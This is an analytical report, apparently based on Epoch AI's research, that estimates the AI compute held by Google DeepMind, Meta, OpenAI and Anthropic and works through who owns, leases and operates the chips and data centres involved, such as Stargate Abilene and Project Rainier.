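| Nvidia chips owned by the parent (H100e) | 1.23 million (0.95–1.58) | 1.84 million (1.42–2.37) |
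| Other chips owned by the parent (H100e) | 3.73 million, TPUs (3.07–4.55) | 0.46 million, AMD (0.34–0.61) |
| Total owned (H100e) | 4.98 million (4.25–5.85) | 2.31 million (1.87–2.84) |
| Share in operation | 0.69 (0.55–0.88) | 0.74 (0.62–0.91) |
| Operating fleet (H100e) | 3.42 million (2.62–4.55) | 1.72 million (1.31–2.29) |
| Lab's share of the operating fleet | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) |
| Rented from other companies (H100e) | none added | 0.09 million (0–0.28) |
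| Lab's compute (H100e) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |

For DeepMind, the calculation is 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46, or about 1.58 million H100e. The 46% has its own derivation, which begins with a statement by Alphabet that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. DeepMind's models use part of that half too, because Google Cloud sells Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, to businesses. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately:

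DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

The first product is Cloud's half of the fleet multiplied by the fraction of that half that runs Gemini for businesses. The second is the internal half multiplied by the fraction of it used for DeepMind's research and for Gemini in consumer products.

Alphabet has disclosed only the even split among these numbers, and it has not said whether it measures the split in chips, power or money. The result hardly depends on the split. If Cloud's share were 55%, DeepMind's would fall by only about one percentage point, because Gemini uses a good part of both halves. The result depends much more on the 35% and the 57%, which are both guesses.

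Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses 35% of Google Cloud's computing capacity, with an interval from 20% to 61%. The estimate relies on a comparison with Google's competitors. Epoch AI believes that Anthropic sold the most AI to businesses in 2025, followed by OpenAI and then Google. Anthropic probably had less than 1 million H100e for all its inference, so Gemini's business customers probably used less than that. Cloud had about 1.7 million H100e, half of Google's operating fleet, and the capacity that Gemini didn't use went to customers who rent chips or run other companies' models. The comparison gives a rough upper limit for DeepMind's share but no lower limit.

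Some of the evidence for the 57% share of the internal half comes from a cost item in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.8 billion in 2025. Most of it pays for shared AI research, but it also covers some legal, personnel and philanthropic costs. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year and had about 900,000 H100e for that work. Google's compute is cheaper because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company a profit margin. Epoch AI puts Google's cost at under $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the Alphabet-level spending went on compute, DeepMind would have had more than 1 million H100e for research alone, which Epoch AI thinks is perhaps too high.

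A million H100e would already be 58% of the internal half. DeepMind's total also includes the chips that serve the Gemini app, which had over 750 million monthly users, and the AI summaries in Google Search. If the accounts are informative at all, they therefore suggest a share above 57%. SemiAnalysis gives an even higher estimate, that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute, or 80% of the internal half. That would leave only 10% of the whole fleet for consumer Gemini, advertising, YouTube, maps, translation and Waymo. This is hard to believe, because Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, where recommenders may take half of the AI chips. Epoch AI's 57% is a compromise between these considerations, with an interval of 40% to 81%.

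Even if Google published DeepMind's exact share, the lab's final interval would stay wide because of uncertainty about how many chips Google owned and how many were running. The top would still be about 1.7 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times now. In May, Epoch AI put Google's operating fleet at around 4 million H100e, assuming a one-quarter lag, compared with 3.42 million in the September model. Taking 46% of 4 million gives 1.84 million, which would put DeepMind ahead of OpenAI's 1.74 million, so the choice of lag is enough to reverse the order of the top two labs.

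DeepMind's growth rate is even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which implies almost fourfold growth in a year. But Google did not disclose Cloud's share of its computing capacity for 2024, so Epoch AI applied DeepMind's estimated 2025 share to that year, with a wider uncertainty interval. The implied growth therefore mainly reflects the growth of Google's whole fleet, and Epoch AI calls the 2024 estimate "a fairly unprincipled guess".

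### Google's allocation in 2026

Alphabet expects "just over half" of its machine-learning compute to go to Cloud in 2026, so the split has apparently changed little. Outside demand has grown much faster than that suggests. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) reports that Cloud's revenue grew 48% year on year in the last quarter of 2025 and 82% in the second quarter of 2026. But revenue is a poor measure of Cloud's share of the chips, because the whole fleet was growing at the same time and Cloud's revenue also includes office software, security services and Gemini subscriptions.

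Two other changes will complicate the next estimate. Google has begun selling TPUs to selected customers for their own data centres, and expects most of the revenue from these sales in 2027. Google will not own those chips, as with the TPUs that Anthropic ordered from Broadcom. Google has also agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026. The end-2025 estimate for DeepMind adds no rented chips, but an end-2026 estimate would have to consider them.

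### The evidence on Meta's split

Meta has not published even a partial split. The 52% in Epoch AI's calculation is based on a few indirect clues, so it is very uncertain.

Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than to generative AI. Recommenders may still have received less than half of the new AI chips, because the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. Suppose the core business took 51% of capital spending, and AI of all kinds took 70%. The 30% unrelated to AI belongs to the core business, which leaves 21% of the total for recommenders, or 30% of the AI spending. If all of Meta's capital spending went to AI, the recommenders' share would be 51%, or higher if the core business took more than 51%.

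Analysts' estimates are closer to an even split. In mid-2025, commentators on a podcast put recommenders at 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs, in what Epoch AI describes as off-hand remarks. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute that Meta added in 2025 to MSL. Those additions made up most of Meta's fleet by the end of the year. The fleet grew from about 0.83 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 2.31 million a year later, so half of the additions is about 0.74 million. If Meta's AI lab already had 45% of the older chips, as Epoch AI guesses, its share at the end of 2025 was about 48%. SemiAnalysis, however, says the lab had only a very small share of Meta's compute in 2024. If the lab had almost none of the older chips, its share at the end of 2025 was about 32%, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

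Known training clusters provide a minimum for 2024. Late that year, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, roughly 15% of its AI compute at the time. Meta may never have used the whole cluster for one model. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s.

There are also reasons to think MSL's share rose during 2025. Meta hired aggressively for the lab and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised MSL "industry-leading levels of compute" and more compute per researcher than any other lab. The per-researcher promise can't be converted into a total, because nobody outside Meta knows how many people the company counts as researchers or whether the figure includes the largest training runs. But Meta also has strong reasons to give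 compute to its recommenders, which support an advertising business that earns more than $200 billion a year. SemiAnalysis believes that making them larger is still worthwhile.

So a median slightly above half is reasonable, but I would treat anything from a third to three-quarters as compatible with the evidence.

### Meta as a renter

Meta began signing large cloud contracts in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI lists four that the press reported that year.

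| Supplier | Reported value | Term | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | $20 billion, not officially confirmed | not reported | about $3.3 billion if six years |
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | to the end of 2031 | about $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | six years | about $1.6 billion |
| Nebius | $3 billion | five years | $0.6 billion |

The table may be incomplete. Meta disclosed that it signed $40 billion of cloud contracts in October 2025 alone, and it is unclear how many of the listed deals are part of that total. Meta signed another contract with CoreWeave in April 2026.

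Little of this capacity was running at the end of 2025. According to CoreWeave's accounts, it had revenue of $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 65% of it. No other customer exceeded 10%, so Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of their contract's eventual rate. Epoch AI estimates a 25% chance that Meta was renting nothing at the end of 2025, and its median estimate of Meta's spending on rented capacity is $1.06 billion a year. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, that is enough to rent about 90,000 H100e.

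Meta's rented compute will matter more as the contracts ramp up. Together the four deals come to $7 billion to $8 billion a year, which at the same price would rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what Meta owned at the end of 2025. For simplicity, Epoch AI assigns all of Meta's rented compute to MSL. This makes little difference at 90,000 H100e, but at 600,000 it could raise the lab's total by more than half, even though Meta might well use some of those chips for recommendation systems.

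Meta expected this growth. In autumn 2025 its finance chief said that compute, both in Meta's own data centres and in other companies' clouds, would be the biggest driver of the following year's expenses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates* (2025). Meta's capital spending has also grown, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

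### Whether Meta has begun to sell

Meta spent much of 2026 considering whether to become a supplier as well. At the shareholder meeting in May, Zuckerberg described selling compute as a possibility. On 1 July, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a business to do so. CoreWeave's shares fell almost 14% that day and Nebius's fell 17% (Axios, *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business*, 2026). A week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea, which he said "makes sense" (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

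As of September, there was evidence that Meta intended to sell computing capacity, but none that it had sold any. eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions* found in July that Meta had launched no public compute service and published no prices for businesses. In September, Epoch AI wrote only that Meta "may begin" selling capacity in 2026.

Meta was considering two ways to sell outsiders computing capacity that it had kept for its own use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*. It could run models such as its own Muse Spark for outside developers, or rent out the chips themselves, as CoreWeave does. The choice would affect how Epoch AI counts the chips. Its estimate for DeepMind includes the compute that runs Gemini for Google Cloud's customers. By the same rule, MSL's total would include the compute that runs Muse Spark for outside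 developers, but not chips that Meta rented out directly.

Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) takes the plan as a sign that Meta's own models do not get enough use to fill its data centres. That is plausible, but Meta could also have a few months of spare capacity because a data centre opened before its lab was ready to use it. Madison Rezaei, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that Meta already had 20 gigawatts of capacity, a scale that "easily rivals" the cloud companies. This widely quoted figure is probably a misleading measure of what Meta has to offer. Meta's 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025 would need only about 2.5 gigawatts of IT power, at Epoch AI's ratio for recent Nvidia chips. Even with rapid growth in 2026, most of the 20 gigawatts must be for something other than running AI chips, such as ordinary servers, or at sites still under construction.

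### Separating frontier AI from everything else

Epoch AI says that it has no general definition of the frontier uses it tries to separate from a company's ordinary business.

Meta's recommenders are large transformers, the same type of model as a chatbot, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. A chip that ranks Instagram posts may be identical to one that trains a language model, so a list of Meta's hardware would not show which chips are used for recommendations and which for language models.

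Another method is to count by model, adding any chip that runs Gemini to DeepMind's total. This works for the Gemini app but gives odd results in advertising. Google has used Gemini for about two years to match search queries with adverts, and in April 2026 it said it was deploying the models across all of its advertising infrastructure. Epoch AI tries to include inference of DeepMind's models and exclude advertising systems, but a chip that runs Gemini to choose an advert does both. As Gemini replaces older models inside Google's products, a count by model would show DeepMind's compute rising even if the lab had no more chips for research.

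If computing capacity is counted by purpose, it is unclear how to classify the AI summaries in Google Search, which run on a frontier model but also keep people using a product that earns its money from adverts. Epoch AI includes the capacity they use in DeepMind's total. Someone who regards Search as Google's core business could reasonably leave it out, which would lower the total by an unknown amount.

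A count by division avoids some of this, since it includes only the chips that the lab's managers can assign. This is probably the most useful boundary for forecasting new models, because a lab can move chips between experiments but cannot easily take them from Search. It would also leave out much of the inference that the current estimates include. But even a division can be a broad unit. Meta Superintelligence Labs does basic research as well as frontier work, and Epoch AI's figure covers all of it, not just the team that builds the largest language models.

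Companies' use of the word "frontier" adds to the confusion. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". However, Epoch AI describes Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, as frontier-scale. At the end of 2025, MSL had a million H100e but, by Zuckerberg's usage, had not yet produced a frontier model.

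## OpenAI, which rents from several owners

Unlike Google and Meta, OpenAI relies on cloud partners that own virtually all of its capacity, according to Epoch AI. The best-documented part is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where the land, buildings and chips appear to have three different owners.

### Who owns what in Abilene

The land seems to belong to Lancium, the company behind the "Lancium Clean Campus" where the project stands. The evidence is thin. Baxtel, an industry directory, lists the site as leased from Lancium.

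The buildings are better documented. The data-centre developer Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure to build the first two. Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase, which brought the venture to $15 billion and the campus to eight buildings. The partners' individual stakes are not public. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Blue Owl's funds, says in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) that a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" took a long lease on the whole first phase. Data Center Dynamics, citing earlier reports, identifies the tenant as Oracle.

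According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle owns the chips at the Stargate site in Abilene and OpenAI uses them. This fits what Oracle said on its September 2026 earnings call, summarised in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings "to the customer" and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was trained at "our site in Abilene". Oracle apparently rents the site from Crusoe and its partners.

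The operator is less clear, because running the building is a separate job from running the cluster. Epoch AI treats Oracle as the chip owner but not the operator of the facility, so Crusoe is the most likely company to run the power and cooling. Baxtel lists OpenAI as the operator but says Oracle runs the capacity for OpenAI.

The name Stargate comes from a venture that seems to own none of this. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced it at the White House in January 2025, seven months after construction began in Abilene. *The Stargate Project* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies, lists the first equity funders as those three companies and the investment firm MGX. In mid-2025, Oracle's then chief executive told investors that the venture was "not formed yet", according to Siegler, who also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it had not completed any data-centre deals.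 By February 2026 it still had no staff and was developing no data centres, according to The Decoder, which cites The Information. In practice, "Stargate" is a label for sites that OpenAI's suppliers build under separate contracts, though Kirkland & Ellis, a firm close to the project, mistakenly called it a "federal government initiative".

A count of Abilene's capacity can therefore credit several different companies.

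| Basis of the count | Company credited with Abilene |
| --- | --- |
| Land | Lancium |
| Buildings | Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Chips bought, as in Epoch AI's owners dataset | Oracle |
| Nvidia's revenue by type of customer | Oracle, among the hyperscalers |
| Day-to-day running of the cluster | Oracle, probably |
| Chips used, as in Epoch AI's users dataset | OpenAI |
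| Project name | Stargate, and through it OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX |

The boundary of the Abilene site also depends on how a data centre is defined. Epoch AI defines one as nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or a facility operator. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). If Crusoe runs both facilities, the definition would allow them to count as a single data centre with two chip owners. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's part out of its figure for Abilene.

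### How much of the campus is running

Epoch AI puts Abilene at 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.02 million H100e as of November 2026, which makes it the second-largest known AI data centre by computing power. Crusoe's figure of 1.2 gigawatts covers the same eight buildings but includes cooling and other loads.

Oracle has confirmed only three-quarters of this capacity. The six buildings it had delivered by September draw 618 megawatts and hold about 764,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that the remaining two started up around 1 November, because the third building took about seven months to start operating from a similar stage of construction. Earlier estimates of this kind were too optimistic. In April 2026, Epoch AI believed that four buildings were operating, but Oracle then said that only 200 megawatts, or two buildings' worth, was operational.

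The chip count depends on Crusoe's statement that each building can hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At 2.53 H100e per chip, a full building has about 127,000 H100e. Oracle's deliveries suggest that the buildings are full. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the quarter to August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, for a total of about 200,000 over the two quarters. Four buildings opened in roughly that period, and at 50,000 chips each they would hold 200,000.

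Only one building at Abilene was open in September 2025, so the site held about a quarter of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates Oracle had bought, not half. This weakens Epoch AI's check on that estimate.

### Converting OpenAI's power into chips

At the end of 2025, Abilene's two working buildings supplied 206 megawatts, about a ninth of OpenAI's total compute. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put that total at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI reads these as year-end figures.

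Epoch AI's calculation for the end of 2025 runs as follows.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Adjustment for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Factor for IT power or whole-site power | 0.99 | 0.73–1.05 |
| Factor for errors in OpenAI's figure | 1.04 | 0.90–1.20 |
| Modelled IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441–2,291 MW |
| Deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5–2 quarters |
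| Other IT equipment, as a multiple of server power | 1.14 | 1.00–1.35 |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |

The conversion depends on how much power each chip needs. An H100 accounts for 1,275 watts of server power, or about 1,450 watts after multiplying by 1.14 to cover equipment such as network switches. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e using H100s or 1,210 H100e using GB200s. Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's sales that OpenAI had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, which averages 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100e. The full model's estimate is lower, at 1.74 million, probably mostly because it also includes older A100 chips, which do much less computing per watt.

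The deployment lag matters because Nvidia was switching to Blackwell during 2025. If chips take longer to reach OpenAI, more of the capacity it added that year must be older Hopper chips. Epoch AI finds that uncertainty about the lag changes the estimate by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16, giving a range of about 1.4 million to 2.0 million H100e.

In May, Epoch AI said that if OpenAI's figure meant the power used by the whole site, the estimate would fall by up to 30%, to about 1.2 million. The September documentation gives just over 1 million, which corresponds to the least efficient building in its range, one that uses 1.7 watts in total for every watt used by computing equipment.

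Epoch AI also assumes that OpenAI's figure is slightly more likely to be too low than too high, so it applies a median adjustment factor of 1.04. This is debatable, because Friar presented the figures to show that compute and revenue had grown together, which gave OpenAI little reason to understate its latest number. Without the adjustment, the estimate would be about 1.67 million.

### The check from cloud spending

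OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The last column of the table gives the estimates Epoch AI derives from these sums.

| End of year | Disclosed power | H100e from power | H100e from spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | about 100,000 | no estimate |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

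A simplified version of the calculation assumes that OpenAI's spending grew at a steady rate from one year to the next, which puts it at about $24 billion a year by the end of December 2025. Renting the 1.64 million H100e in the 2025 result at that level of spending would mean paying about $1.70 per H100e-hour, a believable price for a very large customer on long contracts.

The two methods use different data, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI reads OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because that reading is consistent with its price-based estimate, so some of the agreement follows from that choice. The 2024 figures better show how far apart the methods can be.

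Nvidia's annual report provides a rougher check. It mentions one "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, that accounted for a "meaningful" amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of all the computing capacity Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which is consistent with "meaningful", though Nvidia did not give a percentage.

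OpenAI's computing power also grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, measured in H100e. Friar wrote that compute had grown 9.5-fold over the same period, but she was counting gigawatts, and newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's capacity has continued to grow since then. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, and Abilene alone now has well over half as much computing power as OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025.

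### When renting a cluster counts as a lease

American accounting rules, unlike Epoch AI's owners dataset, separate a lab that has a whole campus to itself for years from a customer who rents one GPU for an afternoon. Under ASC 842, the lease standard of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time, in exchange for payment. It must meet three conditions:

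- **An identified asset.** The contract must concern particular equipment, or a physically distinct part of it. The condition fails if the supplier can in practice swap the equipment throughout the contract and would profit from doing so. Replacing broken parts does not count as swapping.
- **Substantially all the economic benefits.** The customer must get nearly all the output of the asset during the contract. Accountants often take this to mean about 90%.
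- **The right to direct its use.** The customer must decide how and for what purpose the asset works. If the contract or the design fixes those decisions in advance, the customer can still meet the condition by operating the asset or by having designed it.

One of the standard's examples is close to AI computing. A customer contracts to use an identified server for three years, and the supplier may replace it only if it malfunctions. The customer decides what to store on the server and how to use it, so the contract contains a lease. In another example, the supplier promises a network service of a certain quality and can reconfigure or replace its servers as it likes, so the contract is for a service.

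Ordinary cloud computing resembles the second example. A customer requests a number of GPUs of a certain type in a certain region. The cloud company chooses the machines, can move the work to different ones, and gives the same machines to other customers later. The customer decides what to compute, but there is no identified asset, so the contract doesn't meet the first condition for a lease. Hosted inference is even less like a lease, because the customer pays for a model's answers and never controls a chip.

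The contract for a dedicated cluster like Abilene could well count as a lease. The chips are in particular buildings, and Oracle would gain little by moving OpenAI's work to another 400,000 chips, even if it had them. OpenAI appears to be the only user, and presumably decides which models to train and when. But the contract is not public. If Oracle promised a quantity of computing rather than these machines, and kept a realistic right to supply it from elsewhere, the contract might be for a service. The same question applies to Oracle's own contract for the buildings, where it is the tenant.

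Passing the test makes OpenAI a lessee, not the owner. A lessee controls the use of the asset for a fixed period and records a "right-of-use asset" on its balance sheet, along with a liability for future payments. The lessor keeps the title, so Oracle could normally still sell the chips or pledge them to lenders, subject to OpenAI's rights, and it gets them back when the contract ends. Some leases transfer the title at the end or include an option to buy, but the lessor owns the asset until then.

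GPUs can still be worth a lot to their owner when a rental contract ends. Magouyrk said that Oracle had renewed or resold the GPU capacity whose contracts ended in the quarter to August 2026 at prices 20% above the old ones, although most of those GPUs were at least four years old. As the owner, Oracle received that gain rather than the customers who had been renting the chips.

Customers can also pay for much of the hardware without owning it. Oracle's capital spending that quarter was $28.45 billion, or $17.97 billion after customers' prepayments, which covered more than a third of the total. Constellation Research does not say which customers these were. A prepayment buys future use of the chips, but Oracle keeps title to them. Magouyrk also mentioned contracts under which customers "bring your own hardware". If those customers keep title to what they bring, a count based on Oracle's capital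 spending would miss those chips, even though they run in Oracle's cloud.

### OpenAI's other landlords

In January 2026, Friar described OpenAI's policy as "partnering rather than owning", to keep its balance sheet light. OpenAI may have adopted this policy partly out of necessity. According to The Decoder, it had tried to build its own data centres but could not get the financing, and went back to separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank.

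Oracle will own most of the resulting hardware. The table lists the seven American Stargate sites as Epoch AI described them in April 2026. The chip owners are based on announcements from 2025, and the capacities are total site power, not just IT power.

| Site | Developer | Expected chip owner | Planned capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW |
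| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW |

By these figures, Oracle would own the chips behind about 85% of the planned capacity, and OpenAI would own none.

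OpenAI has more influence over the Milam County site than a tenant usually has. It leases the site from SB Energy, the SoftBank company that builds and operates it, and invested $500 million in SB Energy at the same time (OpenAI, 2026), so it owns a small part of its landlord. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI also controls the design of the cluster, the racks, the cooling and the power systems. These arrangements do not make OpenAI the owner of the chips, although it may decide which ones SoftBank buys.

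In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy for a much larger campus, separate from Lordstown, on the site of a former uranium plant in Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre, and OpenAI describes itself as the customer. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028.

Nvidia carries part of the risk. It has guaranteed the first 4.25 gigawatts and is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would reportedly pay the difference, up to $105 billion. Nvidia would bear a large part of the loss without owning the campus, so a count of the site's owners would miss this liability. It is unclear who will buy the chips, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

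### What OpenAI owns or plans to own

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was describing its approach differently. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar wrote that the company "can own, partner, or buy". A month later, Friar used the heading "Build for breadth, own for leverage" in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026).

Project Camellia, in Effingham County, Georgia, is the closest OpenAI has to a site of its own. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) says that the company is designing and developing the data centre itself and contracting for 3.2 gigawatts from the local utility, to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026) calls it the first data centre whose development OpenAI will lead. OpenAI was still seeking approval when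 it announced the project in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). A developer can sell a building to investors and lease it back, so leading the project does not guarantee that OpenAI will own the site in 2028.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is further along. It is designed for inference, and OpenAI published the first measured results in August 2026. In a public benchmark using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the chip delivered more output per kilowatt at its peak than the commercial systems it was compared with, and with shorter delays. OpenAI designs such chips with Broadcom in a partnership that SiliconANGLE (2026) values at $10 billion.

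OpenAI can design a chip without owning the copies it uses. If it buys the Jalapeños it uses, it will become a chip owner, even if they run in someone else's building. If a cloud company or a financing vehicle buys them and rents them to OpenAI, that company will be the owner, and OpenAI will be a chip vendor and a compute user. Friar announced working chips but did not say how many or who would own them.

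If a financing vehicle bought the chips, OpenAI would not directly own them or owe the loan that paid for them. A prospectus for OpenAI's planned share sale should show whether it uses such vehicles, what it owes on leases, and what hardware it has committed to buy. But OpenAI filed confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports, so outsiders must rely on its announcements and its partners' accounts until a public version appears.

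For now, OpenAI mainly rents its computing capacity, and it uses several providers, whereas three years ago it relied on one. In August 2026, Friar named Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Oracle and CoreWeave as partners, alongside the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras and the site developers SB Energy and SoftBank. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds, so the chips behind its contract with OpenAI may belong to another company. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI also signed a cloud contract with Google in 2025, but Friar's list does not include Google.

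## Anthropic, which rents and has begun to buy chips

OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, but Anthropic published its own on 26 October 2026, so outsiders can now check some of their inferences about Anthropic's hardware. Anthropic rents general cloud capacity, is the main or only user of a large campus that Amazon owns, and has ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs through Broadcom. It now appears that other companies will own these TPUs and Anthropic will lease them, although in April Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own them.

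### General cloud capacity

In 2025, Anthropic rented computing capacity mainly from Amazon and Google. Microsoft is now a third main supplier, and SpaceX and CoreWeave became suppliers in 2026. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company built its own software to assign jobs to different chips across these clouds, partly to depend less on any one supplier.

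*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $44.9 billion on Microsoft's. Anthropic must pay for this capacity even if it leaves it idle, but only as the providers deliver it. The sums therefore reflect the capacity Anthropic has reserved, which is far more than it has running.

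All three cloud providers also need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that they could put those needs first. The providers invest in Anthropic and are customers for its models. According to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute.

### Project Rainier

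Project Rainier is Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the main campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e, and over 600 megawatts of IT power. Many press reports say that Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, so Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user.

Epoch AI is less sure about a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst says this site also runs on Trainium chips and serves Anthropic. If so, it holds about 300,000 Trainium2s and the two sites together have about a million, which would explain why ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* calls Rainier a "million-chip" cluster.

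In a count by owner, all of this is Amazon's. The Indiana campus alone made up nearly a fifth of Amazon's 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the campus grew by another 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. As with OpenAI's contract for Abilene, accountants might treat exclusive use of a campus as a lease, but Amazon would still own the chips.

### The size of the TPU order

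Anthropic placed its $21 billion of orders for TPUv7 chips in late 2025 and early 2026. In March 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic that year. Epoch AI takes this to be IT power and assumes about 1,700 watts per chip, which is the chip's own 960 watts multiplied by roughly 1.7 for the surrounding equipment:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,700 watts per chip = about 590,000 chips, or roughly 600,000

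600,000 chips × 2.3 H100e per chip = 1.38 million H100e

This is more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The result depends heavily on the wattage assumed per chip. heise's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* uses about 1,000 watts, which leaves out most of the surrounding equipment. At that wattage, the same gigawatt would power about a million chips.

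Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million TPUs. A million TPUv7s, at 1,700 watts each, would need 1.7 gigawatts, so the plan probably included both chips rented through Google Cloud and chips ordered through Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* attributes the whole gigawatt for 2026 to the Google Cloud agreement. But lenders have since financed more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems specifically for Anthropic, which supports Epoch AI's view that this gigawatt is separate from ordinary cloud rental.

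Another 3.5 gigawatts should follow from 2027. That would be about 2.1 million chips at the TPUv7's wattage, but Anthropic (2026) describes the capacity as "next-generation", so the number of chips is hard to predict.

Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic received few or no chips in 2025, because Broadcom's executives mentioned its orders in December but no deliveries. In March, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that 2026 was "off to a very good start". Epoch AI treats 250 megawatts, a quarter of the annual target, as a loose upper limit for the first quarter of deliveries, which would be about 150,000 chips, or 340,000 H100e.

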